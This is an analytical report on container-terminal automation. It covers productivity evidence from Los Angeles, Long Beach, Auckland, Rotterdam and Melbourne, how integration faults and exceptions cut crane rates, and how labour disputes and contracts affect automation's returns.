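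Panellists from both sides of the industry doubted that automation would bring immediate benefits. One port official said the "jury is still out" on whether it affects productivity at all. Panellists preferred longer opening hours, more use of trains and better training. Terminal operators shared the doubts about automation even though their own trade association had just commissioned a study in favour of it. One said of automating early, "I don't want to be the guinea pig." However, the three operators came from Yusen, Fenix and Total Terminals International, not from the two automated terminals, TraPac and Long Beach Container Terminal. The interviews therefore show why other operators hesitated, but they provide little evidence on how the automated terminals performed.

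The UCLA Labor Center took its main job figures from Flaming and Burns, so its report doesn't independently confirm them. The report also cites simulations by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, which found that further automation would leave the county with 3,480 to 6,450 fewer jobs after ten years. The simulations assumed that operators would automate 50 to 90 percent of the port jobs at risk and that productivity would rise 10 percent. They are useful for estimating the effect on the local economy under those assumptions, but they don't measure what automation has done.

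The centre's most useful addition is its account of how jobs changed. Driverless vehicles displaced many drivers but gave clerks more vehicles to supervise, and the 2023 contract created a separate "automation clerk" job to handle exceptions. A count of lost hours does not measure this kind of change. The centre recommended more research on the quality of the remaining jobs.

### Separating automation from everything else that changed

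Newer figures from Long Beach don't settle the argument because they combine all of the port's terminals. *Port of Long Beach Sets All-Time Cargo Record* (2026) reports 997,177 TEU in September 2026, 25 percent more than a year earlier, and the port says it had no congestion. Officials credited high diesel prices and restrictions at the Panama Canal, among other things. The only terminal they singled out was Total Terminals International, for a record month of rail traffic. The weekly averages from 2020 and 2021, in which Long Beach Container Terminal did better, remain the best comparison of truck times.

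Even with good data for each terminal, the effects of automation would be hard to separate from those of other changes made at the same time. Long Beach Container Terminal got more land, a new layout and new equipment along with its automated cranes. TraPac's estimated yearly capacity rose from 882,000 to 1.6 million TEU, but its expansion also included new buildings and truck gates.

Some differences between terminals come from their location rather than their yard equipment. The Vincent Thomas Bridge keeps the largest container ships from reaching TraPac. According to the Journal of Commerce (2025), raising the bridge by 26 feet would increase the effective capacity of TraPac and two neighbouring terminals by roughly 20 percent. TraPac's results may therefore understate what its automated cranes could do with larger ships.

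The effects of automation are easy to confuse with those of electrification, most clearly in the pollution figures. Long Beach Container Terminal emits 85 percent less diesel soot than a traditional terminal at the ports, according to LAist. The reduction comes largely from replacing diesel engines with electric motors, which can also power equipment that has a driver.

The reduction in labour is easier to attribute to automation. Automated vehicles need no drivers, and four people could not operate 48 cranes without automation. The employers' and the union's figures both show that hours per container fell. New quay cranes or larger ships may have contributed, but they would not explain why work on land fell so much compared with work on board. The size of the effect is uncertain. The union estimated that two-thirds of the longshore jobs at Long Beach Container Terminal had disappeared, while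 the employers' figures imply a smaller reduction, of a third to a half, for the two terminals together.

The two terminals' results for speed and land use reflect the combined effect of automation, rebuilding and public investment. They would help an operator planning a similar project, but would be a poor basis for forecasting what automated cranes would add to an existing yard whose land, berths and ships stayed the same.

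TraPac has automated and conventional berths on the same site, so researchers could compare the two directly if it published figures for each. The UCLA Labor Center recommended requiring operators, unions and other parties at the ports to share more of their operating data.

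## How integration faults and exceptions slow automated terminals

The figures from Los Angeles and Long Beach cover whole terminals, so they don't show where containers lose time between ship and gate. A terminal works only as fast as its slowest necessary step, so speeding up any other step doesn't make the terminal faster. Automation also ties the steps together more closely, because software has to coordinate handovers that drivers used to settle by eye or by radio. Auckland, New Zealand's main import port, worked on an automated yard for six years but abandoned it in 2022, mainly because the software never became fast and stable enough.

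### The slowest step

Suppose each quay crane at a terminal can make 35 moves an hour, the vehicles serving it can carry 28 containers an hour, and the yard can take in 30. The terminal then handles 28 containers per crane per hour. Different investments would change that rate as follows.

| | Quay crane | Vehicles | Yard | Terminal's output per crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terminal | 35 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
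| Faster crane | 45 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| More vehicles | 35 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| More vehicles and a faster yard | 35 | 33 | 36 | 33 |

When quay cranes are already waiting for vehicles, a faster crane adds nothing because it only waits longer. Extra vehicles help until the yard becomes the bottleneck. According to *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems*, the quay crane is the slowest step at many automated terminals. A faster crane does help at those terminals, as does having the crane load one container and unload another on the same round trip.

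A real chain is usually slower than its slowest step, because every step stops now and then. If each of the three steps works 95 percent of the time and stops at random, and there is no storage space between steps, all three work at the same time 0.95³, or 86 percent, of the time. This would cut the original terminal's rate from 28 moves an hour to 24.

Storage space between the steps reduces the effect of these interruptions, but some automated layouts have little of it. *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems* describes a layout in which the platform on the quay crane holds two containers and a transfer rack at the edge of the yard holds five. If the vehicles stop, a quay crane making 30 moves an hour fills an empty platform in four minutes. If a yard crane stops, the containers from that quay crane fill an empty rack in ten minutes.

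### How one fault spreads

Moving a single container takes several exchanges of data. The terminal operating system issues an order, for example to take a container from a quay crane to a slot in the yard. Fleet management software picks a vehicle and a route. The vehicle's controller steers, brakes and reports its position. At the yard, the vehicle and the stacking crane must both confirm that they are in place before the crane lifts the container. The crane's controller then reports where the crane put the container, and the operating system updates its records.

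The parts of an automated terminal's system often come from different suppliers. According to MSC NewsWire, the equipment maker Terex Port Solutions agreed to supply Auckland's port with the fleet manager, a navigation system that located vehicles using ground antennae, controls for the fences and handover areas, safety controls and various sensors. Terex had used the fleet manager and navigation system at other automated terminals, but had to adapt both for straddle carriers. The package had to work with the port's own operating system and with carriers that people still drove.

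Suppose the terminal operating system lists a container one slot away from its actual position. At a conventional terminal, the driver sees the right container, picks it up and tells the planner. An automated crane stops when its sensors don't find the expected container, and waits for a remote operator to check through a camera. The waiting vehicle blocks its lane, others queue behind it, and a few minutes later the quay crane has nowhere to put its next container. McKinsey concluded that automated ports, unlike conventional ones, can't confine a problem to a single step.

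Machines can also block one another when nothing is broken. For example, a quay crane may be holding an import container and waiting for an empty vehicle, while every vehicle in its lane carries an export container that the same crane has to lift first. A driver would back out of the lane, but automated vehicles stay put until the software finds a way out or a person intervenes. This deadlock can happen when an operator schedules each type of machine separately. Engineers have designed methods that schedule cranes and vehicles together and keep vehicles from meeting head-on or crossing at the same moment. But *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems* treats each vehicle as a point and ignores its length, so a schedule with no conflicts in the model could still cause conflicts at the terminal.

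### What exceptions cost

An exception is a case the automated system was not set up to handle, so a person must step in. Some come from misread container numbers. When Auckland put cameras over its rail line to read the numbers, staff still had to check what Ports of Auckland (2018) called "exceptions". Others come from damaged containers that a machine can't grip, or from fog and rain that obscure a sensor's view. A late truck also causes an exception, without any fault at the terminal, if the yard crane has already moved the truck's container to the front and now has to work around it.

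People notice things that no sensor was designed to detect. *Lessons in Failure* (Haworth and Smith, 2023) reports that Grant Williams, an Auckland dockworker, had often stopped a machine because of a sound, and that he said an automated one would have kept going until its sensors triggered a stop. The International Transport Workers' Federation commissioned the report, but his point is hard to dispute.

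The cost of exceptions depends on how often they happen and how long each one lasts. If a normal crane move takes t minutes, and a share p of moves stop the crane for an extra d minutes, then:

crane rate = 60 ÷ (t + p × d)

With two minutes a move and no stoppages, a crane makes 30 moves an hour. The table gives the rate with stoppages.

| Share of moves that stop the crane | 2-minute stop | 10-minute stop | 30-minute stop |
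|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.7 | 28.6 | 26.1 |
| 2% | 29.4 | 27.3 | 23.1 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

A system that handles 95 percent of moves perfectly can therefore lose a fifth of its speed. Ten-minute stops on 1.5 to 3.5 percent of moves would be enough to cause the entire 7 to 15 percent fall in productivity that McKinsey's respondents reported. These figures are illustrative, but even reliable equipment can have problems with 5 percent of moves. If a container goes through five automated steps and each works 99 percent of the time, almost 5 percent of containers will have a problem in at least one step.

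Conventional terminals have damaged containers and late trucks too. They differ from automated terminals mostly in how long each problem stops work. If a driver can sort out a problem in two minutes and a remote operator needs ten, the same 5 percent of difficult moves slows the conventional terminal by 1.4 moves an hour and the automated one by 6.

Handling exceptions faster can raise a crane's output more than buying faster machines. Suppose a normal move takes 2 minutes and 5 percent of moves are stopped for an extra ten minutes, so the crane averages 24 moves an hour. Cutting the normal move to 1.8 minutes raises the rate to 26.1, while halving the length of each stop raises it to 26.7. An operator could shorten the stops by putting more people in the control room, though their wages would offset some of the saving on drivers.

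The formula assumes that every exception stops the crane. Many don't, because they happen at a step with time to spare or the storage space between steps doesn't fill up before someone fixes the problem. The terminal loses ten minutes of output when the bottleneck stops for ten minutes, but it may lose none if another step stops for that long.

### The barriers McKinsey's respondents ranked

McKinsey's respondents ranked exceptions only fourth among the barriers to automation, after a shortage of skills, poor data and departments that worked separately. Respondents with experience of automation said specialised technical jobs were the hardest to fill, and that even experienced engineers could take up to five years to train. Port managers complained of missing or incompatible data formats, which made it hard to find out quickly why a machine had stopped.

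Yet McKinsey also writes that many ports find exceptions the greatest single challenge in raising productivity. Both statements can be true if skills and data largely determine whether a project gets finished, and exceptions determine how fast the terminal runs afterwards. The barriers also overlap, since engineers without good data will take longer to clear each exception.

More than 60 percent of the operators in the survey agreed that many exceptions probably meant the port had automated its manual processes in the wrong way. McKinsey advises operators to simplify processes before automating them. For example, if truckers can change a booking by phone, by email or at the gate, and clerks have always reconciled the three, the operator should first move everyone to one method. Otherwise its programmers have to write rules for all three, and for the cases where they conflict. Simplifying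 processes does little about exceptions caused by fog or bent containers.

Even a normal automation project produces 3,000 to 5,000 incident logs, according to McKinsey, followed by months of work to stabilise the system. A team that closed 20 logs each working day would need between seven months and a year to clear them. Owners who plan on full output from opening day ignore a delay that the industry considers normal. McKinsey also thought that converting a terminal in steps would probably work better than converting it all at once. Auckland tried to convert in steps and found that this approach has drawbacks too.

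### Auckland's automated yard

The council-owned Ports of Auckland ran a fast conventional terminal. Its cranes averaged 36.6 moves an hour in its 2016 results, the highest rate in New Zealand, according to MSC NewsWire. But the port had little land and had met strong opposition to extending into the harbour. Container Management's *Ports of Auckland to automate its container terminal* (2016) reported that the port planned to automate, which would raise yearly capacity from about 900,000 TEU to between 1.6 and 1.7 million without more land. It planned to finish the project in 2019 and cut about 50 dockworkers' jobs.

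The port ordered 27 automated straddle carriers to stack containers and serve trucks. The terminal would have been semi-automated, with people still driving the quay cranes and the carriers beneath them. The new carriers could stack containers four high instead of three, which alone would have raised capacity by a third, to about 1.2 million TEU. To reach 1.6 million, the terminal also had to turn over each yard slot a third faster, so the plan relied on the software working quickly as well as reliably.

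The port had no spare site, so it converted the terminal while ships kept coming, which it compared to "having heart surgery while playing rugby". The port estimated that construction cut the terminal's capacity by about 20 percent in 2018, and a logistics company put the loss at 20 to 30 percent. The port then divided the terminal into an automated yard, on about a third of the site, and a manual one. According to Haworth and Smith, the automated yard was usually less than half full from 2020 to 2022, while the manual yard was near or over capacity. When the automated carriers stopped, the terminal couldn't easily use the space set aside for them.

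Ports of Auckland (2021) told its customers and shareholders that the first phase was due to start in March 2020, but the country went into lockdown a few days before. The automated yard served its first ships that September, and by early March 2021 it had handled more than 40,000 containers from over 70 ships. Haworth and Smith compare a slightly later count of 50,000 with "about 650,000 containers" for the whole port, and conclude that the manual yard did over 90 percent of the work. The 650,000 figure is almost certainly in TEU, since the port handled 818,238 TEU in that whole financial year. At 1.5 TEU per container, the automated share was nearer 12 percent, which is still low for a yard that covers a third of the site.

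In November 2020 the port took the automated carriers out of service for an urgent software repair. Later that month one of them failed to make a turn, toppled over a concrete barrier and hit a container. In June 2021 a software fault sent another carrier's load into a stack. Nobody was hurt, but the port went back to testing in a smaller area.

AJOT's *Ports of Auckland outlines the timetable for completing automation* lists four conditions the port set for extending automation to the whole terminal: a completed safety review, an agreed level of productivity, an agreed level of software stability, and enough trained staff. The port would then close the terminal for 84 hours to convert the manual half, and it expected productivity to drop when work resumed. The conditions were sensible, but the port adopted them about five years after signing the contract, and the completion date kept changing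 in the meantime.

| When the port gave the date | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2020 |
| March 2021 | Later in 2021 |
| July 2021 | March 2022 |
| August 2021 | 30 June 2022 at the latest |
| June 2022 | Cancelled |

*Ports of Auckland promises to finish automation by June* (Bevin, 2021) reported the last of these deadlines. The port cancelled the project three weeks before that deadline.

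### Why the port stopped

ChannelLife's *Ports of Auckland ends automation project and loses $65m* reports the port's explanation for ending the project. The port had to integrate equipment and software from several vendors while meeting productivity and safety targets. The project was two years late, the system was not performing as expected, and the board had no confidence in any estimate of the remaining time or cost. Two independent assessments had found that the system needed much more time and money, but neither could determine how much, as Wade (2022) also reported in *Ports of Auckland Ends Automation Project*. Roger Gray, the chief executive, blamed the software, which he said was unstable and could not run at the necessary speed.

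The port expected to write off about NZ$65 million, mostly for software and the guidance system. The final write-off was NZ$63.1 million, which turned an underlying profit of NZ$27.4 million into a loss of NZ$10.3 million, according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland announces $10.3m full year loss*. The port kept the new wharf, the cranes and the stronger paving. Haworth and Smith cite industry estimates that the project cost up to NZ$400 million. When observers suggested a similar figure in 2021, the chief executive at the time said the true cost was much lower. It isn't clear whether the estimates include the assets the port kept.

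A review by Mark Binns, an infrastructure expert, found that many of the problems began with the original contract. The port had agreed to it without adequate guarantees of the software's performance, and had accepted the risk that the software wouldn't work with the port's existing systems, NZ Herald reported. The supplier had advised the port since 2012 and helped set the assumptions behind the plan. The project team worked apart from the rest of the company and had too few people who knew the terminal's daily operations. Binns also found that someone had made important acceptance tests easier to pass, but he could not establish why.

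Separate departments were third on McKinsey's list. Auckland was also short of skills, because pandemic border closures kept foreign technicians out. The contract made both problems worse because the port bore most of the cost of integration failures, which gave the supplier less reason to find them early.

Gray told RNZ that the port had rejected this automation project but might consider other kinds of automation later (*Ports of Auckland scraps $65m automation project*, 2022).

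### How much of the slowdown came from automation

Auckland's crane rate fell by 31 percent between 2018 and 2021. The figures below come from the port's annual reports, as reproduced by Haworth and Smith.

| Year to June | Crane rate | TEU | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35.6 | 973,722 | First automated carriers arrive |
| 2019 | 32.5 | 939,680 | Construction at its peak |
| 2020 | 30.8 | 880,781 | Testing, then the first lockdown |
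| 2021 | 24.6 | 818,238 | Automated yard serves ships |

More than two-fifths of the fall came before the automated yard had served any ships, so faulty carriers can't explain that part. The conversion work probably can, at least for 2019. The port said that construction had reduced capacity and caused it to lose a shipping service.

The steeper fall in 2021 had several causes. Ships arrived off schedule, and the port couldn't find enough crane drivers. It also lost working hours by separating its staff into groups to limit infection. NZ Herald reported a crane rate of 24.6 moves an hour for the second quarter of that financial year, against a target of 32, and a ship rate of 37.5, against a target of 75. Dividing the ship rate by the crane rate gives about 1.5 cranes working on each ship, while the targets implied 2.3. At the slower crane rate, 2.3 cranes would have made about 58 moves an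 hour. The lack of working cranes therefore accounts for slightly more of the shortfall than slow cranes do, which fits the shortage of drivers.

Automation may have contributed to that shortage. Haworth and Smith say that the port froze hiring and that the threat of redundancy encouraged dockworkers to leave. They also point out that other New Zealand ports went through the pandemic without problems on this scale. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that automation made Auckland's slowdown worse, but not for blaming automation for all of it. Their estimate that the project cost the port and the country NZ$1.2 billion depends heavily on how much of the shipping delay one attributes to automation.

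Three workers also died at the port between 2018 and 2022. Automated machines did not directly cause any of the deaths. Haworth and Smith argue that managers pushed the manual crews to make up for the automated yard. However, the first death, in August 2018, came two years before that yard served ships.

The terminal recovered after it returned to manual work. DCN's *Port of Auckland beats expectations* reports that in a later year the port handled 883,516 TEU and the share of ships leaving on time rose from 49 to 72 percent. Volume was still below its 2018 level. The end of the pandemic's disruption would also have helped the recovery.

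### Slow starts that ended, and one that may not have

Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam also started badly, but its crane rate rose from 20.8 gross moves an hour on one ship in 2015 to 33.1 in its best shift in 2022. The average time per move fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Using the best shift exaggerates the improvement, but the cranes' motors are unlikely to have become that much faster, so most of the time saved probably came from less waiting and fewer stoppages.

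Auckland's board gave up on its automated yard 21 months after the yard first served ships. DP World's remotely operated quay cranes took just as long to reach their promised speed, and Maasvlakte II took more than four years to begin its steady improvement. So the board could not have known from poor early results alone that its system would fail. The former chair and chief executive still say it could have worked.

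Delays disrupted operations more in Auckland than at Maasvlakte II. APM Terminals built Maasvlakte II on empty land and had an older terminal in the same port, so it could correct faults without taking space from a working yard. In Auckland, testing occupied a third of the city's only container terminal for every extra month it continued. The board also had two assessments in which experts couldn't estimate when the work would end. An owner in that position can reasonably stop a project that a richer owner with more space would continue.

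Victoria International Container Terminal (VICT) in Melbourne, a fully automated terminal built on a new site, is harder to judge. Its cranes were close to 25 moves per hour each in its first year, according to WorldCargo News' *VICT eyeing 25 MPH*. Several years later, the Australian dockworkers' union put the rate at 18 to 20, compared with 26 to 30 at two manual terminals in the same port. VICT replied that restrictive labour practices left its cranes idle during shifts, and that a crane rate doesn't reflect the whole terminal.

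VICT has reported more than 60 gross moves per hour at the berth, in line with other Melbourne terminals, and aims for 80. If that rate and the union's crane rates are both right, VICT needs about three cranes to match what a manual terminal does with two. Its ships wouldn't wait longer, but it would have to buy and maintain the extra crane. These figures don't show that its cranes became faster after the first year.

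### Whether machine learning reduces the losses

Machine learning could help with several kinds of exception. Better image recognition would misread fewer container numbers, and better predictions of when trucks will arrive would let planners keep the right containers near the top of the stack. But there is very little evidence from working terminals on whether it does help.

The most recent field result is a claim by an operator and its supplier. YILPORT, a Turkish terminal company, says yard cranes at its Gebze terminal made 21 percent more moves an hour within three months of the installation of software from Kaleris (Strong, 2026, *YILPORT Gebze boosts RTG productivity*). The software tracks demand from ships, trucks and the yard, and recommends which of 31 cranes should take each job. YILPORT plans to use it at three more terminals in Portugal and Sweden, which suggests the company is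 satisfied.

The companies describe the product as optimisation and don't say whether it uses machine learning. They give no comparison with similar cranes that lacked the software, so some of the gain could come from a busier season, when more trucks arrive and a yard crane makes more moves an hour. If YILPORT also counted moves made only to reach buried containers, the number of trucks served may have risen by less than 21 percent. Human dispatchers still receive the recommendations and can ignore a bad one, so the result is weak evidence about faults in a yard where software gives the orders directly.

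Even a real gain of 21 percent in the yard may not make ships leave sooner. At the terminal where the cranes can handle 35 moves an hour, the vehicles 28 and the yard 30, it would raise the yard's rate to 36, but the terminal would still handle 28 because the vehicles could move no more.

Research on predictive planning is further from practice. Cooper (2024), in *Applying Predictive Machine Learning to Expand Flow in Container Yard Operations*, scored containers on factors such as contents, weight and how long they could stay without a storage charge, and used the scores to decide where each should go. Dividing the yard into sections reduced processing time by 11 percent. Adding the scores raised the number of trucks served per day from 37 to 49, or 32 percent. But Cooper tested this on a hypothetical yard with 63 sample containers, and compared it with a yard that placed containers at random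 and didn't stack them. Real planners already do better than that, so a working terminal would probably gain less.

Neither result measures exceptions or integration faults. To show that machine learning reduces them, an operator would have to record the number and length of stoppages at its bottleneck before and after installing a tool. A tool that only recognised the easy cases faster would not change a crane's rate of 24 moves an hour, but halving ten-minute stops from 5 percent of moves to 2.5 percent would raise it to 26.7.

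## Labour disputes and what they do to automation's returns

Operators sometimes blame unions when automated terminals are slow, as VICT did in Melbourne. Disputes have reduced what some owners earn from automation, but mostly by delaying projects and raising costs rather than by slowing the cranes.

### Four effects of a dispute

A dispute can delay or prevent automation, so the owner gets the savings late or never. But a delay in installing machines can't explain disappointing crane rates, which are measured once the machines are working. Delay does more harm at a terminal that is converting in stages, because part of the yard stays out of use for longer, as it did in Auckland.

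A union can also win rules that require more workers than the machines need. The extra workers raise the cost of each move without slowing the crane, and those in the control room might even clear exceptions faster. A staffing rule lowers the crane rate only if it forbids a faster way of working, for instance by requiring a person to steer a machine that would be quicker on its own.

Workers may take part of the saving as higher pay, shorter hours or earlier retirement. The crane rate stays the same and the terminal still needs less labour per container, so the gain is just as large, but the owner keeps less of it.

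Workers in a dispute can stop work or slow it down. During a full strike, the terminal assigns no crane hours and makes no moves, so yearly volume falls but the crane rate hardly changes, except perhaps while crews clear the backlog. During a slowdown, the cranes stay assigned but make fewer moves per hour. Slowdowns are therefore the most likely way for a dispute to produce the low crane rates that some automated terminals report.

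### Buying the right to automate on the West Coast

Employers on the US West Coast bought the right to mechanise in 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the dockworkers' union accepted labour-saving devices and gave up rules that made employers hire "unnecessary men". In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed registered dockworkers a weekly income if new methods, rather than a decline in trade, reduced their hours.

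Some minimum staffing requirements remained. A basic gang for general cargo usually had eight people, and employers had to add four when the gang loaded cargo by hand. Mechanical loading could therefore cut the gang from 12 to eight. If the two sides disagreed about staffing for a new method, employers could use their own figure until the grievance procedure settled the dispute. A stoppage that broke the agreement reduced the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the yearly contribution.

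The union made a similar trade for automated terminals in 2008. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019), a 2002 contract, reached after a ten-day shutdown of the coast's ports and a federal injunction, had already let scanners, GPS and cameras replace clipboards. The 2008 contract recognised the employers' right to use robotic equipment and gave union members the work of maintaining and repairing it. Registered dockworkers who couldn't get a full week's work because of technology also received a guaranteed income.

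When TraPac automated in Los Angeles, the union asked for more staff on the stacking cranes. An arbitrator refused in May 2014, noting that the cranes ran automatically at least 70 percent of the time and that the union accepted that fully automated equipment had no minimum staffing requirement. Surplus crane operators therefore probably don't explain TraPac's results, at least in the yard.

Disputes still caused delay. The two sides did not reach their next contract until February 2015, almost eight months after the old one expired, and the association accused the union of slowdowns during the talks. The association also cited a Journal of Commerce report that the old arbitration system had discouraged some operators from investing in automation. The new contract introduced three-person arbitration panels to make rulings more predictable. In 2019 a union local appealed against a coastal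 permit for automated equipment at APM Terminals' Pier 400 in Los Angeles.

The association wrote its letter to defeat that appeal, so its account is one-sided, although the contract clauses and rulings it quotes are specific. The association gives no crane rates, but it reports that dockworkers' average yearly pay rose 59 percent between 2002 and 2018, or about 14 percent after inflation, to $171,110. Only two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated by then, so savings from driverless machines can't account for much of this rise, which employers granted partly in exchange for permission to automate later.

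### Rotterdam's job guarantee

Rotterdam's dispute began as Maasvlakte II and Rotterdam World Gateway were opening. In December 2015 dockworkers rejected an offer from the terminal operators (Morris, 2015, *As Robots Muscle In, Rotterdam's Dockworkers Vote to Strike*). The union expected automation to eliminate nearly 20 percent of the port's jobs within two years and wanted nine years without layoffs. The employers offered four and a half. In January the union's members held a 24-hour strike that affected the terminals of APM Terminals and ECT (Offshore Energy, 2016).

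The two sides settled in July 2016. Maritime Professional's *Rotterdam Unions, Container Firms Reach Deal on Job Security* (2016) describes a job guarantee until July 2020 for people who had permanent contracts at the start of 2015. From age 60, dockworkers born between 1952 and 1956 could work 60 percent of their hours for 95 percent of their pay if they agreed to retire at 65. The employers' rejected offer would have ended at about the same time as the guarantee. The main new concession was a separate arrangement for 120 people at a nearly bankrupt labour supplier.

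The measures cost €20 to €30 million, which the companies and the port authority shared. That is 4 to 6 percent of the €500 million that APM Terminals spent on the first phase of Maasvlakte II alone, so paying for labour peace reduced the return on automation only slightly.

Automation was only part of the threat to jobs. In *Agreement on job security reached at Port of Rotterdam*, the European Transport Workers' Federation blames overcapacity as well as automation. Estimates of the jobs at risk by 2020 ranged from 200 to 800, depending on how the industry developed. Rotterdam's container volume had fallen slightly in 2015, and two large new terminals opening in a shrinking market would have taken cargo from the older ones even if they had been conventional.

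### The 2024 strike and the new East Coast contract

On the US East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association has resisted automation more firmly than the West Coast union. Its previous contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides had agreed on staffing and worker protections (Fortune, 2024). In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days over pay and automation. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years, on condition that the two sides settled the automation terms by mid-January (Fortune, 2025).

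They met the deadline and signed the contract in March 2025. Press reports in January had said that full automation was ruled out and that ports would have to hire new workers when they introduced technology. The United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 2030, is more specific.

| Subject | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Pay | The top hourly rate rises from $39 to $63 by October 2029 |
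| Full automation | No new fully automated terminals and no fully automated handling equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction" |
| Quay cranes | No remote operation |
| New yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, but a union operator must control the container's movement when serving ships or trucks |
| Yard crane staffing | At least one operator per crane while ships and trucks are both being served; local talks decide staffing when only a ship is |
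| Clerical work | No use of automation, AI or quantum computing to perform it |
| Other new technology | Agreement on staffing first, or a binding arbitration award |

The contract requires an employer to identify any work the technology will create, propose staffing and provide training. The two sides also promise to develop a way of auditing the jobs created. The contract has no general rule that each new machine must come with a new job. Its firmest guarantee is a minimum of one operator per yard crane. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

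Employers have a way past a deadlock. The two sides have 120 days to negotiate locally, after which a joint committee and then an arbitrator can decide. If every stage runs to its limit, this takes about seven months plus the hearings. An operator can't order the equipment until the process ends, so the delay adds to the time it takes to build a crane.

*Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, an article in the pro-union publication Labor Notes, says the contract's terms rule out the kind of automation used at Long Beach Container Terminal. That is right for new terminals. Even a semi-automated one would be hard to build under the contract, because a person would have to control the yard cranes for the moves that matter most for serving ships and trucks.

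The staffing minimum can be expensive. Suppose a yard crane serves ships and trucks at the same time for 4,000 hours a year, and one person could otherwise supervise four such cranes. Giving each crane its own operator adds 3,000 hours of labour per crane each year. At the 2029 top wage of $63, plus $19 an hour in benefit contributions, those hours cost $246,000 per crane, or almost $10 million for 40 cranes. At the old wage and benefit rates, they would have cost $171,000 per crane. Higher pay makes automation more attractive to an owner who can reduce staff, but the minimum prevents those reductions.

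The union's president, Harold Daggett, estimated that the whole contract would cost employers $35 billion, up from $18 billion for the previous one, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. Few terminals on these coasts have automated equipment, so most of the increase can't be a share of savings from automation.

### Australia's dispute over automation and AI

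DP World runs container terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle. In late 2024 and early 2025 it decided to go ahead with automation projects at all of them except Fremantle. Its workforce agreements, approved in 2024, require talks on jobs and rosters at least nine months before a new system starts. The union has no veto, and a three-person panel makes a binding decision on anything left unresolved. The working week will be 32 hours unless both sides agree otherwise. Anyone who loses a job to the change gets an extra 15 weeks' redundancy pay, though the panel can reduce this for employees who take unlawful industrial action.

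Some employees argued that the workforce could nominate its own member of the panel, separately from the union, and the union came to support them. The disagreement held up the panel's formation. In May 2026, a Federal Court judge ruled in *DP World Sydney Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union* (Shariff, 2026) that the company and the union each nominate one member and agree on the third.

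At Fremantle, DP World plans to move quay crane drivers from their cabins to desks in a nearby building. The union said this was automation and had to go through the same process. In *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*, Banks-Smith (2026) ruled in July that it did not have to. The drivers will still steer with joysticks, and the crane stops if they let go.

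In its evidence in that case, the company says it hopes for an extra 1.6 gross moves an hour from each crane, about 5 percent of the agreement's target of 30. Each gang would keep the same staff, but the terminal would need fewer gangs. Permanent staff would keep their pay, while casual and variable-pay workers would lose work. The extra moves could plausibly come from easier changeovers, since drivers now swap every two hours and a swap can take up to 20 minutes. Either outcome will be weak evidence about driverless equipment, because people will still make every move.

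The Maritime Union of Australia's *DP World automation and AI will sink waterfront productivity* (2025) argues that the wider programme exists only to eliminate labour. The union says DP World has admitted that productivity won't improve, but quotes no statement or figure from the company. It also complains that DP World announced the plan just after finishing pay talks, when workers had lost most of their bargaining power. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports that workers can't legally strike over the plan until the resulting agreements expire in 2028.

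By 2026 the union was presenting the dispute as one about AI as well as driverless trucks. It says DP World is testing software to schedule dockworkers' shifts, a job that office staff do now. In a national advertising campaign, it warns workers in other industries that their jobs could be next. Port Technology's *Maritime Union calls for AI regulation in Australian ports* reports that the union has also called for government rules on AI in ports and pointed to a cyberattack that paralysed DP World's terminals. The attack came before the planned automation, so terminals with human drivers are vulnerable too, though automation could make an attack harder to work around.

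The union estimates that up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 percent of the workforce, are at risk. It wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay as a "social dividend", according to Freight News' *Dockworkers demand 28-hour week over AI*. The current week is 32 to 35 hours.

A shorter week would cost DP World much less than keeping all the jobs. Suppose automation cuts the hours of work needed by 60 percent, and the remaining workers go from 32 to 28 hours a week for the same weekly pay. The company then needs more people to cover the same work, so its wage bill falls to 46 percent of the old level instead of 40, and it keeps nine-tenths of the saving. If it also had to avoid all job losses, as the union demanded in 2025, it would save no wages until people retired or left.

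According to a report that a tax-justice group prepared with the union, wages have fallen from about half of DP World's Australian revenue to a third since 2019. Dockworkers don't necessarily earn less, because the share would fall that far if revenue rose by half and the wage bill stayed the same. The report attributes the revenue growth to higher charges for trucks, and the shift happened before the new machines arrived. Still, the report supports the union's fear that customers won't see lower prices if automation cuts costs.

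### Do unions explain the disappointing results?

Labour conflict doesn't seem to have been the main cause of slow cranes at Maasvlakte II. The cranes were already slow before the strike. If conflict had been the main cause, they should have sped up once the two sides settled, but the terminal's steady improvement began almost three years after the job guarantee. Tension during the long negotiations may have hurt performance in the first year, but it can't easily explain the three years that followed.

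Auckland's slow start had a technical cause, and McKinsey's respondents did not rank labour conflict among their top four barriers. This shows that equipment can be slow without a dispute, though it doesn't prove that labour relations were good at slow terminals.

Unions may explain more of the result at VICT, where the company says that labour practices leave cranes idle during shifts. It could support this claim by publishing net crane rates alongside gross ones, with the cause of each stoppage. The claim would hold if the cranes match those at manual terminals while they are working and most of the idle time comes from staffing, but not if they wait mainly for vehicles or software.

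Labour problems that affect every terminal are a weaker explanation because they don't account for differences between automated and conventional ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025) cites an official estimate that more than 590 people in the port of New York and New Jersey received $147 million in special pay, partly for hours when they didn't have to be at work. This overstaffing developed at a port where most container handling is conventional.

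Unions have a stronger influence on whether terminals automate at all, but in GAO's interviews some operators that hadn't automated cited other reasons: low volume, lack of space and high cost. Morris adds that East Coast ports were spending their money on deeper harbours.

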